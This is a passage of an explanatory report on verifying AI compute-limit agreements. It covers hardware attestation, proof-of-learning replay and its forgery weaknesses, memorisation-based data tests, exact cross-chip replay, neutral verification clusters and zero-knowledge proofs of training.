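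A US regulator checking an American developer could probably accept Nvidia's signatures, as could American officials checking whether a data centre in Malaysia has the chips it declared. Under a treaty with China, however, any Chinese doubts about Nvidia's firmware would extend to the signatures. Baker and colleagues list several ways an untrusted hardware designer could undermine the evidence. It might keep copies of the secret keys, misuse its authority to sign firmware or hide a backdoor in the design. It might also publish a false speed for the chip, which would distort any compute estimate based on chip-hours.

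Nvidia's recent conduct makes it a less plausible neutral witness between the US and Chinese governments. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs must use its Fleet Intelligence software to show where the chips are, as reported in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia will also send inspectors, and quotes the company as calling US national security and technological leadership "core priorities". This may make Nvidia's evidence more useful to the US government, but it will not reassure China's. The US government would have the same problem with attestation by a Chinese chipmaker.

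Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG's openly published processor to serve as the neutral third party, because no existing institution is trusted by all the major powers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the United States already monitors chip exports closely, and that such a processor could make this oversight more transparent and multilateral.

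Even if the security processor had an open design, a verifier would still have to trust the accelerator beside it and the factories that make both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* finds that two sides sharing a data centre to rerun each other's work would need to trust every company in the supply chain, including the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron. Open-source processors exist, but they are far slower than current AI hardware. The paper warns that a data centre both sides could trust might take years of joint work, though several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with chips that neither side fully trusts.

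## Can replaying parts of a training run prove that the record is true?

A verifier can check a developer's record of how it trained a model by repeating some of the training on its own machines and seeing whether it gets the same weights. This doesn't require a signature from a chipmaker. Repeating all of the training would take too much compute, and the weights rarely match exactly even when the record is true, so the evidence is usually a partial and approximate match.

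### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents a replay protocol for settling who owns a model. Someone who steals a weights file can claim to have trained it, but only the real owner should have the training transcript. The transcript contains checkpoints from regular intervals, the order of the data between them, hashes of the data, and settings such as the model's design and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The owner encrypts the transcript so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it so that a thief can't copy it and claim to have been first.

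The verifier then works through four steps:

1. It checks the starting weights. They must either pass a statistical test for randomness or come from an earlier model with a proof of its own.
2. It measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints. In each epoch (one pass through the training data), it picks the segments with the largest moves.
3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of a chosen segment and repeats the training with the stated data and settings.
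4. It measures the distance between its own result and the next checkpoint in the transcript, and accepts the segment if the distance is below a set tolerance.

Distance is calculated as it is on a map, but instead of two coordinates there is one for every weight in the model. The verifier replays the largest changes first because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger's shortcuts tend to produce large jumps.

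The verifier has to replay training in segments because rounding differences grow over a run. Jia and colleagues repeated the full training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, from the same starting weights and with the same data order. The repeat ended 96% as far from the original as an independently trained model would. When they repeated one update at a time, the gap never exceeded about 0.1% of that distance. A useful tolerance is larger than the error from honestly replaying one segment and much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

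Checking only the segments where the model's weights changed most may save little work. Developers commonly save one checkpoint per epoch, which makes each epoch a single segment, so checking one segment per epoch means repeating the entire run. Saving ten checkpoints per epoch would cut the work to a tenth but take ten times the storage.

Forging a transcript can take less computation than training the model, although Jia and colleagues argued that it would take at least as much. An early counterexample worked only against weak settings of the protocol, but *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that such forgeries could pass under a wide range of settings. One weakness is that the tolerance has to allow for noise in honest runs, and nobody can model that noise precisely enough to say where honest records end and forged ones begin.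 Another is that the verifier checks only some segments, so a predictable rule for choosing them gives a forger some influence over which ones are checked.

Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a protocol secure without a better theory of deep learning. For example, it is an open question whether someone who has only the finished weights could find a valid training path to them with less compute than training takes. They did not find a practical attack of this particular kind.

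### Why a regulator needs more

A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't have the training record, and has little reason to forge one if that costs more than training a model. A developer hiding a breach is a stronger adversary. It has the true record, the data and the cluster that did the training. It may also be willing to spend more on a false record than it spent on the model, so a proof that forgery costs as much as training would not necessarily stop it. A developer near a compute limit also wants to hide some of its training, whereas a thief exaggerates how much it did.

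Shavit defined the regulator's version of the problem and named it proof-of-training-transcript, but did not solve it. The verifier starts with a weight snapshot from a chip and has to establish which data and settings produced it. Choi and colleagues then worked on a slightly narrower problem, proof-of-training-data, in which the verifier has to establish only which data produced a given set of weights.

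Under this definition, a protocol must accept an honest record with high probability. It must also reject, with high probability, any computationally feasible forgery that names a different dataset. The second requirement has two parts. Faithfulness means that the declared checkpoints came from the declared training. Uniqueness means that the developer can't find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights through honest training.

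Choi and colleagues offer three main tests, which they describe as heuristic, and don't claim to have a protocol that meets this definition. They assume that the developer trusts the verifier with its data, code and weights.

### Rerunning a segment

The first test, which they adapted from Fang and colleagues, compares the error in a rerun with how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = ‖Ŵ − W₂‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)

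W₁ and W₂ are the declared checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, Ŵ is the result of the rerun, and ‖ ‖ is distance. If the declared training and the rerun both moved the weights a distance of 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 2%. If they moved the weights only 0.2, the same gap would be an error of 100%. A fixed tolerance would treat the two cases alike.

Replaying part of a training run can reveal checkpoints that do not follow from the declared training. It takes more compute than the other two tests, so the verifier can replay only some segments.

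### Checking what the model has just learned

The second test relies on a pattern in how models memorise. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text, so a lower loss is better. Choi and colleagues compare the loss on a passage d from the training data with the average loss on held-out text that the model never trained on:

memorisation(d) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

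Suppose the average loss on held-out text stays at 3.0 while the loss on one passage falls from 3.1 to 2.8 over a segment. The passage's memorisation, which is the held-out average minus the passage's own loss, rises from −0.1 to 0.2. On average, memorisation of a passage peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then slowly fades. If a checkpoint did not come from training on the declared data, the peak is missing. The test therefore detects invented checkpoints. It also detects transcripts that join two different runs, because memorisation of earlier data ends abruptly at the join.

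Memorisation can also set an upper limit on how much declared data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the held-out passages with the smallest jumps in memorisation, say the bottom tenth, and counts how many of the declared training passages fall in the same range:

share skipped ≤ (share of declared passages in that range) ÷ (share of held-out passages in that range)

Passages that the developer skipped should behave like held-out text. If 10% of the held-out passages fall in the range but only 1% of the declared passages do, the developer skipped at most about 10% of the data. If it had skipped half, at least 5% of the declared passages should fall in the range, and the limit would be 50% or more. A high limit does not prove that anything is missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which segment to rerun.

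### Fixing the seed in advance

The third test addresses uniqueness. The developer must calculate the random seed from its own data:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the items of training data, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one character in one document changes the seed and therefore both of these.

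This counters forgeries in which the developer picks starting weights or data to steer the training towards a result it already has. The developer has to fix the data before it can know the starting weights or the order of the documents. The verifier can recalculate the seed and check the starting weights against it, which is a much stricter test than checking whether they look random.

To check the order, the verifier uses memorisation again. If the declared order is false, a passage from the declared segment has about an even chance of showing a larger jump than the median training passage. The probability that at least 70 out of 100 such passages would do so by chance is about 1 in 25,000.

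The argument for uniqueness is informal. It assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, which no real function is, and that different random starting points lead to widely separated final weights. The second assumption is usually true of large neural networks but false for the simplest linear models, which reach nearly the same final weights wherever they start.

### What the tests caught, and what they cost

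Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which divided the run into 18 segments. They also examined three models from the Pythia family, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because the nonprofit EleutherAI had published the exact order of the training data. The table shows the test results for four kinds of false record.

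| False record | Memorisation test | Rerunning a segment |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Detects the join | Can confirm it |
| Invented checkpoints | Detects them from 1% of the data | Can confirm it |
| Declared data left out | Detects even a small omission | Can confirm it |
| Undeclared data added | Misses it | Detects it, if the verifier picks an affected segment |

The last row matters most for a compute limit, because a developer who hides data also hides the training done on it. The memorisation test can't detect this, since the verifier doesn't have the hidden data. In the experiments, one segment contained either 50% more web text or 5% more text of a different kind, code from GitHub. Both additions made the weights move unusually far, so the verifier could tell which segment to rerun, and rerunning it revealed the extra data.

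These defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, which matters little for enforcing a compute limit. If two of the 18 segments contained 5% more data than declared, total compute would be only about 0.6% higher, far less than the 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines. But missing that much data could be serious under a rule against training on particular data, such as a set of dangerous biology papers.

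The figure of 1.3% of training compute covers the memorisation and seed tests. The verifier measures losses on 1% of each segment's data at two checkpoints, and on samples of the same size from held-out text and other training data at one checkpoint. These are four passes over 1% of the data, and measuring a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, or 1.3%. For Larch's run, that would be about 32,000 chip-hours, or 16 hours on the whole cluster. Rerunning a segment would add another 5.6% for each of GPT-2's 18 segments.

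### The chance of missing a false segment

A careful forger would try to avoid triggering the tests that take little compute, so the verifier also reruns some randomly chosen segments. Suppose Larch saves a checkpoint every 12 hours, which divides its 50-day run into 100 segments, and the verifier reruns ten. If five segments are false, the first pick misses them with probability 95/100, the second with probability 94/99, and so on. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives a 58% chance of missing every false segment.

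| False segments out of 100 | Chance that ten random reruns miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.06% |

To bring the chance of missing all five false segments below 5%, the verifier would have to rerun 45 of the 100, almost half the training. Shorter segments greatly reduce the compute needed, because the chance of catching a false one depends mainly on how many segments are rerun, not on how long they are. If Larch had saved 10,000 checkpoints and 5% of the segments were false, 59 random reruns would give the same assurance with 0.6% of the training compute.

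Storing many checkpoints is a problem. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes, so 10,000 would need 13 petabytes. To avoid this, Choi and colleagues suggest, for future work, that the verifier choose a segment for the developer to repeat. The repeat would run on the developer's own cluster and save checkpoints more often than in the original run, and the verifier would then check a short piece of it.

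The arithmetic is exact, but it assumes that the developer can't predict which segments will be rerun and that rerunning a false segment always shows it to be false. The second assumption is harder to satisfy.

### False claims about the data

A developer can forge a training record by submitting the real checkpoints but claiming that other data produced them, for instance to hide its use of copyrighted books. If the false data is the same size as the real data, the compute total is still correct, but the record can't be used to enforce rules about what data a model may be trained on.

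Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested how well forged training records survive close checking. They first measured how much honest reruns vary, using four small models with up to 5.7 million parameters. In 32-bit arithmetic, reruns of a single update differed from the original by at most about 10⁻⁶. When published forgery methods replaced a whole batch of data, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as those from honest reruns, in both 32-bit arithmetic and the standard 16-bit format. A verifier that knew the normal level of noise would easily reject these forgeries.

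The margin was smaller in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer significant digits. Replacing a whole batch produced errors about 100 times as large as the noise in an honest replay, and replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than that noise. Developers commonly train large language models in formats like this, with much bigger batches, so single false entries may be hard to detect in the models that regulators care about. Wholesale falsification should still be detectable, but the margin measured on these small models may not hold for larger ones.

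Verifiers may also struggle to determine the normal level of noise. A verifier with an RTX 4090 might see normal errors of 10⁻⁸ on its own card and set its tolerance there. An honest developer that trained on an older Tesla V100 would then fail, because the errors between the two cards ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. Raising the tolerance would let the honest developer pass but would also make forgery easier.

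Suliman and colleagues also asked whether a perfect forgery is possible. For basic, fully connected networks, they proved that two different batches of one example each can't produce the same update. For larger batches, they proved that under certain conditions infinitely many other batches produce the same update, as long as the data can take any numerical value. But real images have whole-number pixel values, and nobody knows an efficient way to find an alternative batch that also consists of valid images. They conjecture that finding one is infeasible.

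In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (USENIX Security 2025), Chang, Jiang and colleagues tried to replace this case-by-case testing with a general analysis. They divided forgeries into those that falsify the training procedure and those that falsify the data. For the first group, they proved that the path of the weights depends less on the training data than in an honest record. The proof assumes that a forger can't train the same model with less compute without using the finished weights, and that finding data to produce a chosen update takes more compute than calculating an update.

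Their test follows from that result. The verifier constructs artificial data that would reproduce the declared path, trains new models on it and measures their accuracy. Data built from an honest path should produce more accurate models than data built from a forged one. In six combinations of image models and datasets, the honest record beat all seven forgeries with the largest artificial datasets. The smallest margin was 7%, and with smaller artificial datasets a forgery sometimes did better.

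This is more useful for an ownership dispute than for a regulator. The theorem covers only forgers who use less compute than honest training would need. The test also picks the best of several competing records, but a regulator normally has just one. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no strict security proof for their implementation, and they leave applying it to large language models to future work.

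### Why the same run ends differently on different chips

If honest reruns matched exactly, a verifier could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes instead of distances. Exact matches are already possible on a single type of chip, at least for small runs. Suliman and colleagues got zero error on the same GPU after turning off auto-tuning, which tries several ways of doing a calculation and picks the fastest. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) reports replays of two complete runs of 2,048 updates, starting only from their seeds. The final weights matched bit for bit, even when one run was replayed on a second RTX 4090. Jia and colleagues proved that errors must accumulate over a run, but their proof assumes fresh random noise at every update, so it doesn't apply when the software removes that noise.

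Turning off auto-tuning is not enough to make different types of chip produce identical results. Chips differ in the number and size of their processing units and in how fast they fetch data from memory, so they still add numbers in different orders and round differently. In tests by Suliman and colleagues, the error between an RTX 4090 and a V100 was larger with auto-tuning off.

### Making replay exact across chips

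*Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism*, by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, describes a way to get identical weights on different GPUs. The trainer calculates with more digits than the result needs and then rounds. Since the chips' results differ only in the last digits, rounding removes most of the differences.

Rounding doesn't remove all the differences between chips' results. If two chips round to the nearest hundredth, one that gets 0.1250001 rounds up to 0.13, while one that gets 0.1249999 rounds down to 0.12, so rounding makes a tiny difference much larger. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor (the party repeating the run) rounds the same way. But this would create a mismatch when a result is already close to a whole hundredth. If the trainer rounds 0.1300001 down to 0.13, an auditor that gets 0.1299999 and also rounds down would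 get 0.12. In such cases, the trainer logs "ignore" instead of a direction, and both sides round to the nearest hundredth.

Srivastava and colleagues trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2, using 64-bit calculations rounded to 32 bits. The results were identical for every pairing of the Nvidia A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. On average, the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per update.

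Exact matches also make disputes easier to settle. Both sides hash their checkpoints and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, where a single hash at the top commits to everything below it. If the top hashes differ, the two sides work down the tree, halving the range each time, until they find the first checkpoint they disagree on. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten rounds. A judge then has to repeat only the training between the previous checkpoint and that one.

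In a prototype, the method increased the trainer's time by 20–40% and the auditor's by 30–70%. The auditor also repeats the entire run, which would take too much compute for a regulator to do for every model, though it could use the same logs to check random segments. The logs are also large. GPT-2's took up about 20 megabytes for an update on 512 tokens, or 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would need about 580 petabytes, and probably more because V3 has far larger layers. A developer that can repeat its own training exactly might avoid storing all the logs by recreating them only for the segments the verifier chooses.

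The logs give a dishonest trainer a little freedom, because the auditor follows the rounding decisions recorded in them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer has little room to change the model, because the logs contain so few corrections and the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings. They leave a full analysis to future work.

### What a successful replay shows about the chips

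A replay method that works on any chip can't show which chip the developer used. Suppose Larch declared that it trained on Hopper chips but used Blackwell. The verifier reruns several segments on Hopper, follows the rounding log and gets exactly the declared weights. The hardware declaration would still be false, even if the transcript were accurate about the data, the settings and the total compute.

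Replay with a tolerance has the same limitation if the tolerance is wide enough to cover differences between chips. A strict replay without rounding logs could do better. In tests by Suliman and colleagues with auto-tuning off, records from an RTX 4090 and a V100 each matched exactly when replayed on the same type of chip, but not on the other. A match on only one type of chip would be evidence of which type was used, but the developer would have to train in a way that preserved the difference.

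Transcripts are better suited to compute limits than to export controls. Once a verifier has confirmed a transcript, it can count the operations directly, without guessing utilisation. But the verifier needs other evidence to find out which chips were used and where, such as an attestation or a weight snapshot that ties the transcript to a particular chip.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

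The largest model in any of these experiments, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, is less than a six-hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3. Some evidence on scale is encouraging, because Choi and colleagues found that the memorisation pattern becomes clearer as models grow. They also found that it weakens near the end of training, when the learning rate falls.

Segments of larger training runs are harder to replay. In a large run, thousands of chips add their results together over a network, and an exact replay must also add them in the same order. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. An approximate replay is less demanding, but the verifier still needs suitable hardware. To repeat one of Larch's 12-hour segments, it would need 2,000 similar chips for 12 hours, or 200 for five days if the model fits on them. If the developer uses its own proprietary chips, the verifier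 may be unable to buy them.

Reinforcement learning undermines the advance commitment to the seed. The seed depends on the whole dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model writes much of its own training data during training, so the developer can't hash the dataset at the start. Choi and colleagues' protocol does not cover reinforcement learning. It can handle datasets that arrive one after another by calculating a new seed for each, but every dataset has to be large enough that the developer can't try different orders until it finds a convenient one.

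A verifier could still rerun the updates by treating the model's saved attempts as ordinary data. This would confirm how the weights changed, but the verifier would also have to repeat the generation to check that the model wrote those attempts. Rerunning the updates would also miss any attempts that the developer generated and discarded, because they leave no trace in the weights. Suppose a developer generates ten attempts for every one it trains on, all of the same length. Generating them takes 20 operations per parameter for every six used in training, so a perfect replay of the updates would account for less than a quarter of the compute.

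## Can training be verified without revealing the model and its data?

Replay is one of the most informative checks on a training run, but the developer normally has to give the verifier its data, code and weights. A company might accept that from its own regulator under strict conditions, but it would be much less willing to give the same files to inspectors who report to a rival government. Researchers mainly propose either running the checks in a sealed cluster that both sides trust, or having the developer keep the files on its own systems and send the verifier a zero-knowledge proof about them.

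### What each check exposes

| Method | What the developer has to show | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimates | Model size, amount of data, chip-hours | A regulator or the public |
| Traces in weights | The weights | Everyone if the model is open; otherwise the verifier |
| Records kept by chips | Hashes or operation counts, then the transcript behind a hash | The verifier |
| Network recorders | Hashes of traffic, then samples of it, possibly including customers' questions and answers | The verifier |
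| Signed attestation | Chip identities, firmware versions, hashes of data and weights, the training software | The verifier, a code reviewer and the chipmaker |
| Replay | Data, code, settings and checkpoints | Whoever reruns the training |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Hashes, the length of the run and the model's rough size | The verifier |
| Declarations and inspections | Sites, numbers of chips, cluster layout | Inspectors, and perhaps their governments |

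Baker and colleagues consider information about which chips a company owns much less sensitive than information about what the chips were used for. A list of data centres has little direct use for a competitor. A hostile state could use it to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Declarations about how the chips were used are more dangerous to share because they contain valuable model weights and training methods.

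### Why a leak could cost more than the rule gains

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of the training run without needing the chips, the data or the engineers. Under a treaty that limits training compute, the theft might also go unnoticed, because the thief's chips would have done no forbidden training and accurate records from them would show nothing wrong. A treaty meant to limit the number of dangerous models could then help a government it restricts obtain one.

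Even a developer that follows the rules risks having its model leaked through an inspection. If Larch's model is worth $1 billion and each inspection has a 1% chance of leaking it, Larch's expected loss is $10 million per inspection.

Such risks can prevent an agreement. According to Baker and colleagues, avoiding leaks that threaten national security has historically been crucial to getting states to accept verification, while trade secrets have been a lesser concern. Shavit writes that the strictest possible measures may be counterproductive, since arms control research suggests they can make states less likely to comply.

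Limiting the verifier to yes-or-no answers protects the weights well, because a one-terabyte weight file contains eight trillion bits and each answer reveals at most one. But one bit may be enough to reveal a trade secret, such as whether a model uses a particular training method. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the questions as well, for example by letting the verifier's tests run the model but not read individual weights. The developer could also inspect the tests in advance, but then it could prepare its model to pass them.

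### A neutral cluster

Shavit proposes a cluster that both parties trust, with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. For Larch, the procedure would be:

1. During training, Larch keeps a transcript detailed enough to repeat the run on similar hardware.
2. Larch sends the verifier the hashes of the weight snapshots its chips recorded. With each, it sends a hashed transcript, which has separate hashes for the settings, every checkpoint and every item of data. It may also have to say how far the weights moved between checkpoints.
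3. The verifier chooses which chips to inspect in person, which segments of training to rerun and which data to examine.
4. The verifier gives the relevant hashes to the neutral cluster, and Larch supplies the files. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes.
5. The cluster retrains the chosen segments and checks that the results are close enough to the weights the chips recorded.
6. The cluster reports only "passed" or "failed". A failure leads to an investigation.
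7. If the transcript passes, the cluster tests it against the rule itself, for instance by checking a sample of the data or the finished model's score on an agreed benchmark.

Because the verifier never sees the files, it has to trust that the cluster runs the agreed programs correctly, and Larch has to trust that only the result leaves the cluster. A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it together. If the two sides were rival states, both would also need to trust the companies that made the cluster's chips.

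The verifier could use the separate hashes in step 2 to test whether Larch had trained on a well-known book, unless Larch added a secret random string to each document before hashing it.

Size is a harder problem. Shavit's proposed cluster is meant for small amounts of training and would struggle with even one of Larch's 12-hour segments. He also suggests building a separate cluster for each type of chip, to avoid compatibility problems. The clusters could stay small if the developer's own data centre did most of the recalculation and the neutral cluster only checked its answers. Building clusters that both sides can physically secure is still an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

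A neutral cluster would have partial precedents. The US Census Bureau runs secure data centres where researchers can study confidential records, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used trusted execution environments in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. Neither project had to satisfy two rival governments. A neutral cluster would also hold the most valuable files of every developer it checked, making it an attractive target for spies.

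### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer keeps control of the files and gives the verifier commitments to them and a proof that they satisfy some statement. The verifier has to trust the cryptography and the software that implements it, but not a chipmaker or a shared cluster.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a developer says that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C. Repeating the multiplication would take the verifier as much work as it took the developer. A cheaper check, known as Freivalds' algorithm, picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

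A × (B × r) = C × r

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), then their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 10), A(Br) and Cr both equal (239, 543). If the developer had changed the 22 to 23, Cr would be (249, 543), and the mismatch would expose the error. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the full calculation takes 4.4 trillion multiplications and the check takes about 800 million. The developer has to commit to C before it learns r, because otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out.

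Here the verifier still sees the matrices. Zero-knowledge systems apply similar random tests to numbers that stay hidden behind commitments. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three main components. The first is a type of commitment that lets the developer prove facts about a large block of numbers without showing the whole block. The second, a "sumcheck", reduces a claim about a huge sum to a short series of random questions, about 30 for a sum of a billion terms. The third, a "lookup", handles functions that are awkward to write as additions and multiplications by proving that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

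The verifier can usually check the finished proof in seconds or less. But a short proof isn't necessarily private. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that people in cryptocurrency often use "zero-knowledge" loosely for any short proof of a calculation.

### Why ordinary proofs change the arithmetic

Freivalds' check fails on the floating-point numbers that AI chips use. The two sides of the equation add numbers in different orders, so rounding can make them differ even when C is correct, and the verifier would then reject honest work.

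Cryptographers avoid rounding errors by doing arithmetic in a finite field, a set of whole numbers that wraps around at a fixed prime, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. With the prime 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. Sums in the field are never rounded, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. To use such a system, a developer first converts the model's weights and other values to whole numbers.

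The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. That may be acceptable for one answer from a finished model, but in training, small differences compound over many updates, so a proof about the whole-number version would not show how the developer arrived at the actual weights.

The conversion also makes proofs slow. AI chips are fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning update of a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

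### What these systems have achieved

Training is harder to prove than inference because each update includes a backward pass and a change to the weights, and a run has many updates. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single update of the image classifier VGG-11. At that rate, a run of 100,000 updates would take almost three years to prove. Another system, zkDL, combines the steps of training into one structure for proving and has handled image models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion.

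Later systems handle larger language models by proving only fine-tuning, not the training of the original model. VeriLoRA covers a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes two to four minutes to prove one update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the update itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces this to 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the add-on. It also combines the proofs of all updates into one 4-megabyte file that a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. But even at 17 seconds each, 10,000 updates would take about two days to prove.

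Liang and colleagues verify the finished model, not its training process. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, however long the training lasted. Such a proof could support a rule about what a model can do, but it provides no evidence about how much compute was used to train it.

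The usual estimate is that proving a complete frontier training run would take about 500,000 times as much compute as the training itself. By that estimate, Larch's 50-day run would take about 68,000 years to prove on its own cluster.

### The June 2026 proposal

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang published *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, which proposes a way to avoid most of that overhead. They work at the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris and at Sorbonne University. Their four-part design would prove randomly chosen parts of the calculation that the chips actually performed, including the rounding.

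**A committed specification.** Before training, the developer writes a precise description of one update, including the size of each layer, the number format, the order of additions and the way the chips exchange results. It then publishes

H(H(specification) ∘ R(data) ∘ R(starting weights))

where H is hashing, ∘ is joining and R is the top hash of a Merkle tree. The verifier never sees the specification. At the start, it picks random items from the committed data, and the developer performs one full update on them and proves that it followed the specification. This ties the commitment to a real calculation.

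At every training update, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer, including the layer's input and output. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, they would hash about 35 gigabytes per update. Each update's hashes are added to a chain, so the developer can't replace them later without detection.

**Network observations.** The developer supplies all the hashes described so far, and could invent a consistent set for a calculation it never ran. So a device on the cables between servers makes its own hashes of the traffic. This check is stronger if the verifier owns the device, but a network card that signs its reports is easier to install.

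**Random challenges.** Before training, the verifier commits to a secret random seed, which it reveals only after the chain of hashes is final. The seed determines which updates and numbers are checked, so neither side can manipulate the selection. For each selected update, the developer reloads the weights and repeats the calculation. It then proves that the selected numbers match the earlier hashes and follow from the specification. If any of those numbers crossed the network, it also proves that they match the device's record. If 1% of the numbers in a block were false, checking 4,605 of them would have about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing every false one.

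For a compute limit, each proof also carries a running total:

total after this update = total before it + FLOP in this update ≤ declared limit

The developer publishes the limit before training, and no valid proof can show a total above it.

### What happened to the 500,000-fold cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute the 500,000-fold estimate to Baker and colleagues and accept it for existing methods, but they reject the conclusion that zero-knowledge proofs must be impractical. They think the overhead comes from converting everything to finite-field arithmetic and proving whole calculations. In their method, the GPUs train the model at normal speed, and the proof program checks a sample of the results instead of repeating the training.

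This works if a sample is enough, but proving the entire run would still be too expensive. By their estimates, sampling within an update reduces the work of proving it by a factor of about 100,000. Proving one update of Llama 3.1 405B would still occupy 1,024 GPUs for seven hours and cost about $14,000. If a run costs $100 million and has 100,000 updates, each update costs $1,000, so proving it would cost 14 times as much as performing it. They therefore prove only a sample of the updates.

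If 1% of the updates were false, a check of 1,000 would miss them all about once in 23,000 cases. But if only one update in 100,000 were false, the check would miss it 99% of the time. Full proofs of 1,000 updates would cost $14 million, or 14% of the training budget. The published cost estimate instead assumes ten full updates and 10,600 smaller checks, for about $326,000.

A compute limit needs fewer checks because hidden training is easier to catch. A larger model than the developer declared would not fit the committed weights, and extra updates would show up as extra traffic. If the developer used α times as much data as it declared, the chance that Q random checks of the data would reveal it is

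1 − α^(−Q)

Seven checks would have a 99% chance of exposing a developer that doubled its data, and 49 would have the same chance of exposing one that added 10%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checks of this kind would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

But the total covers only the declared run. In the basic design, the developer commits to its starting weights but doesn't have to prove that they were fresh random numbers, so the total could omit earlier training. Requiring the developer to derive the starting weights from a committed seed, as Choi and colleagues do, would help close this gap.

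The proofs hide the weights, data and specification, but the verifier still learns how long the run lasted and can infer the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The network device is a bigger privacy concern. Chips often send each other slices of the weights during training, so a device that belongs to the verifier would handle numbers the proof is meant to hide. The developer would have to be sure that only hashes left the device, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not resolve what happens if someone compromises it.

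### Measurements and estimates

The developer has to be able to reproduce its calculations exactly, so the training must be deterministic. The overhead of making it deterministic is the only part of the total overhead that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured on a complete training set-up.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic training | 1.6–8.2% more time | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with eight H100s |
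| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate that assumes improved software |
| Total cost to the developer | About 2–10% | Estimate for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Proof of one full update | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs | Estimate |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimate |

The measured overhead rose with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192, so it may be higher still for longer texts. The test also left out tensor parallelism, which frontier developers commonly use to divide the calculations of a single layer among the chips in a server. When the researchers made its communication step deterministic with existing software, that step lost at least 64% of its bandwidth. They propose writing replacement software and expect the effect on a whole training run to be small, but have not tested this.

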